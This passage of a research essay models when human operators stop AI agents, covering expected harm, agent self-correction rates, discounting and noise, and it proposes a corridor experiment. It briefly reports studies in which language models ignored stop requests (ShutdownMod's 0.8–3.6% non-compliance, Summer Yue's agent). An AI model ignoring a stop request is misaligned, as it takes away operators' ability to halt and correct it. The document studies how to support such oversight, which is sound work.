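Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 19% weren't evidently related to a fault. In these cases, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. The expected-harm formula can't explain this last group unless c also counts unnecessary work.

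Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they waited until the agent stopped, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

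Developers can often sensibly wait until the agent finishes its turn before objecting, because the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and they can usually revise or discard the code afterwards. A model of interruptions should therefore include the option of objecting at the end of the turn, which limits the harm the operator expects from waiting. Without this option, a model fitted to interruptions alone would greatly underestimate these developers' concern about bad code.

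### Errors that agents correct themselves

An operator may also leave a visible error alone because the agent is likely to fix it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web or used desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

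The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. In the computer-use tasks they corrected 54.8%, and the median recovery took two steps. In a separate set of web tasks they corrected 32.8%, with a median of three steps. Some recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps. The web task records contained no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

The forecast policy in D should include these recoveries. Suppose that in ten steps an error will cause a harm of 1 unless the agent corrects it first. With γ = 0.8, an operator who thinks errors are permanent expects a harm of 0.107. If the agent corrects 54.8% of its errors, always within ten steps, the expected harm is 0.049. With α = 1, the chance of a stop at the current step falls from 10% to 5%.

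When the harm is three steps away, many recoveries would come too late. If half take two steps or fewer, expected harm falls from 0.51 to 0.37, and the chance of a stop falls from 40% to 31%. Allowing for recovery therefore reduces early stops proportionally more than late ones.

The forecast should also change while the operator waits. If the agent hasn't corrected an error after two steps, the chance that it ever will falls from 55% to about 38%. As with a stalled robot, an operator who understands this will become more willing to intervene the longer an error lasts.

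A little evidence suggests that people expect agents to recover from errors. In three of the Overcooked trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants noticed that something had gone wrong but didn't find the first error. They said they had expected the agent to correct itself later. This expectation was reasonable in general but wrong in these cases, and a model that treats every visible error as permanent would have predicted a quicker response.

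Agents differ in how many of their own errors they correct. On tasks where all three computer-use agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of them, Kimi K2.5 corrected 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4%. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors. Over all its runs, it left about 0.35 errors per run uncorrected, compared with 1.05 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator who expected Sonnet 4.5 to behave like Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore predict about three times as many uncorrected errors as it leaves, and would stop it too often.

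The operator can also learn from earlier recoveries in the same run. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first correction. But they looked only at pairs in which the agent had corrected the first error, so that type of error may have been easy to fix. Either way, an operator who has seen an agent correct an error has reason to be more patient when it makes the same type of error again.

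Predicting whether an agent will recover from a particular error is harder. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. Nobody intervened in these tests, so they don't show whether acting on the predictions would have improved the results.

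Correcting one error may not save the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. An operator who cares whether the task is completed therefore needs to predict whether the agent will correct all its errors, and it may not, even when it is likely to correct each one.

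Recovery also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. An agent that emails the wrong person can send an apology but can't withdraw what the person has read. D has to include such harm in full, however quickly the agent notices its mistake. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface. Operators may have good reason to be patient about most errors but to stop the agent before it takes an irreversible action.

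### Unwatched agents and stops that fail

An operator can respond to expected harm only if they are watching. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) written by GitHub's coding agent. No person intervened in 58% of them. A lack of intervention could mean that the developer watched and approved of everything, or that they didn't look until the work was finished.

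Products increasingly let operators leave agents unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings make it impractical to start a large task and walk away, because the agent keeps asking for approval. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action for destructive effects before the agent carries it out, and the user is interrupted less often. An operator deciding whether to leave therefore has to predict what both the classifier and the agent will do.

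In the corridor with q = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.8, an operator who watches every step stops the agent before the hazard in 97% of runs. This falls to 45% if the operator has a one in five chance of looking at any given step, and to 19% if the operator watches all of one run in five and none of the others. The last two operators pay the same amount of attention on average, but the one who looks occasionally during every run prevents more accidents.

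A modeller who doesn't know when the operator was looking will probably mistake the operator's absence for tolerance of the agent's actions, and estimate α too low. A learning algorithm that treats every step without a stop as safe makes the same mistake, because the operator may not have been watching. Records of when the agent's window was open, or where the operator was looking, would help modellers distinguish operators who chose not to stop the agent from those who weren't paying attention.

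An agent may also ignore a request to stop, as Summer Yue's did. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models with stop requests and measured non-compliance rates of 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recorded developer sessions. An operator who doubts that a request will work has reason to make it earlier, as with takeovers that may fail.

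## How horizon uncertainty and decision noise change the prediction

The models in the table differ in several assumptions, so when two of them make different predictions about a stop, it is hard to tell which assumption is responsible.

| Model | Trigger | Forecast of the agent | Horizon | Noise | Intervention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (Poletti and colleagues) | D | The agent's policy or the operator's belief about it | Set by γ | Chance rises with D; no stops at D = 0 | None |
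| Accumulated harm (Tennenholtz and colleagues) | Past costs | None | Looks back only | Logistic, with false alarms | None |
| Takeover for h steps (Menkes and colleagues) | Taking over is worth more than leaving | The agent's policy | Set by γ | None | Penalty per takeover |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Negative value of one action | Value already known | One decision | Logistic | None |
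| "Off" model (Jeon and colleagues) | Planned run worse than a frozen one | Whole plan known | End of the run | Logistic | Only the work lost |
| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Expected action worse than the operator's own | Next action only | Set by γ | Probit | k |
| Stalled progress (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | Little recent gain in value | None | Looks back w steps | Two fixed probabilities | None |
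| Trust (Gao and Lee) | Self-confidence exceeds trust | Believed capability | None | Builds up over time | Threshold for switching |

In the corridor, we can change one assumption while keeping the others fixed. Unless otherwise stated, α = 1, γ = 0.8, and the operator is certain that the agent will enter the hazard (q = 1) and stops it with probability 1 − exp(−αD).

### A longer horizon

When the hazard is ten steps away, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.98 raises the chance of a stop from 10% to 56%. When the hazard is one step away, the same change raises the chance only from 55% to 62%. With the hazard n steps away, a 1% increase in γ increases D by about n%, so the horizon matters most when the hazard is far away.

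Over the ten-step approach, both operators stop nearly every run (97% and over 99.9%), so the longer horizon mainly changes when they stop it. With a more reliable agent (q = 0.1), the longer horizon also increases the share of runs the operator stops, from 30% at γ = 0.8 to 59% at γ = 0.98, and nine in ten of those stops are unnecessary.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about the horizon

A modeller rarely knows γ exactly. Suppose half of all operators have γ = 0.7 and half have γ = 0.9, and the modeller doesn't know which kind is watching. Ten steps from the hazard, the first kind has a 3% chance of stopping the agent and the second a 29% chance, so the modeller should predict 16%. Using the average γ of 0.8 gives only 10%.

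The operator may also be the one who is unsure of γ, the chance that the run continues after each step. For example, an operator who thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely averages the expected harm over both values before deciding, and stops the agent ten steps away with 17% probability.

The table gives the chance of a stop at the operator's first look, for runs that start at each distance.

| Steps to hazard | γ = 0.8 | Modeller unsure of γ | Operator unsure of γ |
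|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 54.8% | 55.1% |

When n is 2 or more, spread in γ raises the average of γ^n because γ^n is convex in γ, meaning that the average of two points on the curve is higher than the curve at their midpoint. For example, the average of 0.7^10 and 0.9^10 is 0.188, while 0.8^10 is 0.107. At one step the curve is a straight line, so the spread has no effect on the average.

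The stop rule, 1 − exp(−αD), is concave in D, so averaging two stop probabilities gives less than the stop probability at the average D. The curve for D bends the other way. The unsure operator averages D before applying the rule, so only the curvature of D matters, whereas the unsure modeller averages the stop probabilities, so both curvatures matter. Far from the hazard, the curvature of D has the larger effect. One step away, only the curvature of the stop rule has an effect, and the prediction falls slightly, from 55.1% to 54.8%.

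### What a run without a stop reveals

The modeller's uncertainty shrinks as the run goes on, because long-horizon operators stop most agents early. Suppose the agent starts ten steps from the hazard and gets within three steps without being stopped. The chance that the operator has a γ of 0.9 has then fallen from 50% to about 6%, so the modeller should predict a 30% chance of a stop at the next look, instead of the 40% that applies to a run starting three steps away.

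This also affects the accident rate. When γ is known to be 0.8, 2.8% of runs reach the hazard. With the mixed group of operators, 5.3% do, nearly all of them under short-horizon operators. A modeller who averaged the two chances at every step, as if a new operator arrived each time, would get 2.0%. If every operator is unsure of γ, only 1.7% of runs reach the hazard. Mixing operators and making each operator unsure of γ therefore have similar effects on the first look, but the first raises the accident rate and the second lowers it.

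A learner that pools data from several operators can make a related mistake by inferring the same planning horizon for all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. According to the paper, simple extensions of existing methods can assign every expert the same discount factor, although in many applications the data are sufficient to recover both the reward function and each expert's discount factor.

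### Hyperbolic discounting

An operator who is unsure how soon the run will end discounts harm more steeply over the first steps of delay than over later ones. If the discount factor γ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the operator multiplies harm by 0.8 for the first step of delay and by 0.88 for the tenth. The multiplier rises toward 0.9 because the shorter horizon (γ = 0.7) contributes almost nothing to the average at long delays.

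Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what happens when the uncertainty covers a continuous range. A hazard rate, in this literature, is the rate at which some risk cuts off the future. Here it is the rate at which runs end early, and it has nothing to do with the hazard in the corridor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the derivation. If the rate is a known constant λ, the run lasts until time t with probability exp(−λt). This is ordinary discounting with γ = exp(−λ). If the operator doesn't know λ, the discount is the average of exp(−λt) over the values that λ might have. When those values follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average is

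∫ (1/m) exp(−λ/m) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + mt).

This is hyperbolic discounting. With m = 0.25, it gives the same discount as exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 one step from the hazard, but the two differ at longer distances. An operator who discounts hyperbolically has a 25% chance of stopping the agent ten steps from the hazard and a 7% chance at 50 steps. With γ = 0.8, these chances are 10% and 0.001%.

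If stopping carries no penalty, the slow decline makes the hyperbolic model predict too many early stops. In a corridor of 100 steps, half of the operator's stops would come within the first 17 steps, while the agent is still more than 80 steps from the hazard. Few people would intervene that early, so a hyperbolic model probably needs a penalty for intervening as well.

According to Fedus and colleagues, many experiments have found hyperbolic discounting in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons, although researchers have debated how accurate it is. One sign of it is a preference reversal. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if the choice were between 365 and 366 days from now. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) repeat an older proof that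 exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Preference reversals can make an operator abandon a planned stop. Suppose stopping costs 0.85, the hazard costs 1, and the operator plans to stop the agent at the last step. Ten steps from the hazard, with hyperbolic discounting at m = 0.25, the planned stop has a discounted cost of 0.26 and the hazard 0.29, so the plan is worthwhile. At the last step, the stop costs the full 0.85 and the hazard only 0.8, so the operator lets the agent enter the hazard. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, the operator would have rejected the plan from the start.

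An operator whose hyperbolic discounting comes from uncertainty about the ending rate should carry out the plan. Nine steps without an early end are evidence that the rate is low, and by Bayes' rule its expected value falls from 0.25 to 0.077. The hazard then counts as 0.93 at the last step, which is more than the loss from stopping. A reversal therefore points to impatience, or to an operator who doesn't learn from the run. It also means that people's answers about when they would stop an agent may differ from when they actually stop it.

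### More noise at low and high harm

We can vary the noise by modeling the operator's decision as a logistic choice with an adjustable β, based on D − 0.4, where 0.4 is the intervention cost. An operator with no noise would stop the agent at four steps, where D first exceeds 0.4.

| Steps to hazard | D | Chance of a stop, β = 10 | Chance of a stop, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 5% | 36% |
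| 3 | 0.512 | 75% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 98% | 69% |

Lowering β moves every stop probability towards 50%, which adds stops where harm is low and removes them where harm is high. Because the agent passes the low-harm steps first, the added stops have the larger effect over a whole approach. With β = 2, the operator has stopped 60% of runs by the time the agent is nine steps away. With β = 10, the share of stopped runs does not pass 50% until the agent is five steps away.

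A noisy operator can therefore look cautious. The operator with β = 2 prevents 99.9% of accidents in a ten-step approach, but would also stop 98% of equally long harmless runs. This operator would seem excellent in data from dangerous approaches alone. To measure the noise, a researcher also needs runs in which the operator knows that the agent is safe.

### False alarms over a long run

If an operator has an independent probability p of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, this reaches 50% after about 0.69/p steps. The logistic operator with β = 10 has a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per step when D is zero, so half of all harmless runs would end in a false alarm within 39 steps. Keeping the chance below 5% in a 100-step run requires a β of about 19.

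Accumulated-harm models have the same problem. With b = 6, the setting Tennenholtz and colleagues used, nearly all faultless runs of 5,000 steps would end in a false alarm. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% would require raising b to about 11.5, which would nearly double the operator's tolerance of harm unless the modeller also rescaled the costs.

The assumption that false alarms are independent may be worth questioning. Suppose the average false-alarm rate is 1% per step at the start of a run. If every operator has this rate, 63% of harmless 100-step runs end in a false alarm. If one operator in ten has a rate of 10% and the others never give false alarms, only 10% of runs do.

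### Step noise and lasting differences

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) raises the same objection to the usual logistic models of human behaviour. In one example, a person walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. A model that takes the person's goal as fixed and draws new noise each day treats these as four unrelated mistakes and still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person draws a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it, so past choices help to predict later ones.

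In data from people playing Overcooked, the model predicted players' actions far better than the usual model did, and about as well as one trained by imitation on much more human data. It adapted to a player within a single episode of less than three minutes. A person's habits in stopping an agent are probably consistent too, although the Overcooked players weren't supervising anyone.

To apply the idea to the corridor, we can let each operator draw a threshold for D once and stop the agent as soon as D exceeds it. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution around 0.4, the chance of a stop at the first look is the same as with fresh noise, but the chances at later steps are very different.

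| Steps to hazard | Stopped by now, β = 10, fresh noise | β = 10, lasting thresholds | β = 2, fresh noise | β = 2, lasting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 36% | 36% |
| 6 | 44% | 20% | 92% | 43% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 99% | 56% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% | 69% |

With β = 2, 31% of runs enter the hazard if each operator's threshold stays fixed, compared with 0.1% if the noise is redrawn at each step. Repeated looks give an erratic operator more chances to notice the danger, but they don't help an operator whose threshold stays above 0.8. Another 31% of operators have thresholds below zero and would stop any agent immediately.

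A modeller can distinguish random noise in each decision from lasting differences between people by watching the same people over several runs. If the variation comes from noise, one person's stopping distances should vary as much as those of a whole group. If it comes from lasting differences, each person should keep stopping at about the same distance. Real operators probably show some of both, so a realistic model would give each person their own threshold and add a smaller amount of noise at each step.

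### Four explanations for one early stop

Suppose a typical operator thinks the agent has an even chance of entering the hazard. We can put sensitivity, forecast, horizon and intervention cost into one rule,

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(αqγ^n − k))),

with β = 10, α = 1, q = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and k = 0.4. Four steps from the hazard, this operator stops the agent with probability 12%. Another operator does so with probability 50%. The change in any one of the rows below would fully explain the difference, but the explanations lead to different predictions elsewhere.

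| Explanation | New value | Stop at 10 steps | Stop at 1 step | Stop at 4 steps, agent known to enter | Stop, agent known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | γ = 0.946 | 24% | 67% | 98% | 2% |
| Higher sensitivity | α = 1.95 | 5% | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| More pessimistic forecast | q = 0.98 | 5% | 98% | 52% | 2% |
| Lower intervention cost | k = 0.20 | 18% | 88% | 89% | 11% |

Changing the distance distinguishes an operator with a longer horizon from one with higher sensitivity, but a sensitive operator and a pessimistic one behave identically at every distance. Those two differ only once both know what the agent will do. An operator with a low intervention cost is easiest to identify when there is no danger. More decision noise could also move the typical operator's 12% override probability closer to 50%, so a modeller who doesn't know β has to rule out noise as a fifth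 explanation.

How a design can prevent unnecessary stops depends on their cause. If the operator is too pessimistic about the agent, information about its reliability would prevent them. If the operator finds stopping too easy, a confirmation button might prevent them, but it would also delay necessary stops.

### Why more data may not settle the horizon

The comparison above assumes that only entering the hazard is harmful. If the constraint function is unknown at every position, even unlimited data from the corridor can't determine γ. Suppose the operator's true γ is 0.8 and a modeller assumes 0.5. The modeller can still reproduce every stop probability by treating positions near the hazard as mild violations, with a harm of 0.3 one step away, 0.24 two steps away and 0.19 three steps away. Any γ below 0.8 can fit the data in the same way. A γ above 0.8 would require negative harm, which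 the formula excludes, so the stops give an upper limit on the horizon but no lower one.

Economists have studied this problem for decades in people who choose repeatedly among a few options. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that, without further assumptions, any discount factor can fit the choices if it is paired with the right preferences. Many researchers therefore fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95. To estimate it, they need something that changes the future consequences of a choice but not the immediate ones. In the corridor, distance to the hazard does this if being ten steps away is in itself no worse than being three steps away.

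Abbring and Daljord prove that even this usually narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, but not always to a single one. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. The answer is unique in some simpler problems, including those where stopping ends the decision for good, provided the future consequences vary enough. This is more encouraging for models of emergency stops than for models of takeovers after which the agent resumes. The results also assume that the researcher knows the shape of the noise. Abbring and Daljord cite earlier work showing that any discount factor could fit if that shape is almost unrestricted.

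Allowing for present bias makes estimation even harder. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate, on top of the usual discount for each period. They find that researchers can estimate the product of the two discounts precisely but can't easily separate them. In the corridor, the harm is always at least one step ahead, so the extra discount reduces D by the same proportion at every distance. A present-biased operator therefore can't be distinguished from one with a lower α.

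The way an operator discounts future rewards can seriously limit what a model can learn about their values. Skalse and Abate prove that, if a person discounts in any way other than exponentially, observing their behaviour in one environment may not reveal enough about their preferences to determine the best policy. Observing behaviour under more varied conditions can help, at least with exponential discounting. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for a standard kind of noisy decision-maker, the reward function can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

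### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment could build the corridor on a screen and pay operators according to the results. The agent would advance one step per second, and a safe agent would look exactly like an unsafe one until the last step. The researcher would vary three things independently:

- the distance at which the run starts, for example 3, 10 or 30 steps
- the agent's chance of entering the hazard, for example 0%, 10%, 50% or 100%
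- the charge for stopping, for example 0, 0.2 or 0.4 of the loss from the hazard

This gives 36 combinations. Each person should see all of them several times in random order, because a comparison between groups would mix the effects of the conditions with lasting differences between people. Runs should start at different distances because people who still haven't stopped an agent when it is three steps away are not typical.

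The operators also need to know how reliable each agent is. They could watch practice runs in which each level of reliability has its own agent colour. Before each run, the researcher would ask the operator to estimate the chance that the agent will enter. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people for their expectations in economics generally, because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. If an operator still gives a 30% chance of entry after seeing that an agent is always safe, the model should use 30%.

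A researcher could then work out the unknown values one at a time. If raising the charge by 0.1 lowers the log-odds of a stop by 1, β is 10. If the operator stops an agent known to be safe with probability 1.8% when there is no charge, the log-odds are −4, so the operator's private intervention cost is 0.4. With an agent certain to enter, a 98% chance of a stop at one step and 52% at four steps then imply expected harms of about 0.8 and 0.41. The ratio of these harms gives a γ of 0.8, and their size then gives an α of 1. In practice a researcher would fit all the values together, but this order shows which condition helps estimate which value.

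Estimating γ for one person would take many runs. If the researcher counts only the first look at ten steps, knows that α is 1, and assumes no intervention cost, reliably distinguishing a person with a γ of 0.9 from one with a γ of 0.8 takes roughly 25 to 30 runs. Later looks in the same run add information, but if α is unknown, the researcher also needs runs at other distances.

Three additions would test assumptions in the main design. The researcher could measure reaction time separately by asking operators to press the button when a light comes on. Some runs could have a known chance of ending at each step for outside reasons. If γ reflects the chance that the run continues, it should fall as the chance of ending rises. In other runs, the researcher could withhold the chance of an outside end from the operators, which should make their discounting look more hyperbolic.

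On other runs, operators could set an automatic stop in advance. Abbring and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to restrict their own later choices may be better evidence of present bias than their ordinary choices. An operator who pays for an automatic stop ten steps ahead, but doesn't press the button when deciding at the last moment, would show a reversal directly.

The same data could test the models against each other. If the accumulated-harm model counts only actual damage, it predicts that neither distance nor reliability affects stops before the hazard. MILE predicts that reliability has an effect only at the last step. The expected-harm formula predicts that both affect stops throughout the approach and that the charge for stopping has no effect. This last prediction is very likely wrong, so the formula would need an added intervention cost. To check that the new version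 doesn't fit better only because it is more flexible, the researcher could fit each model to 30 of the 36 combinations and compare their predictions for the other six.
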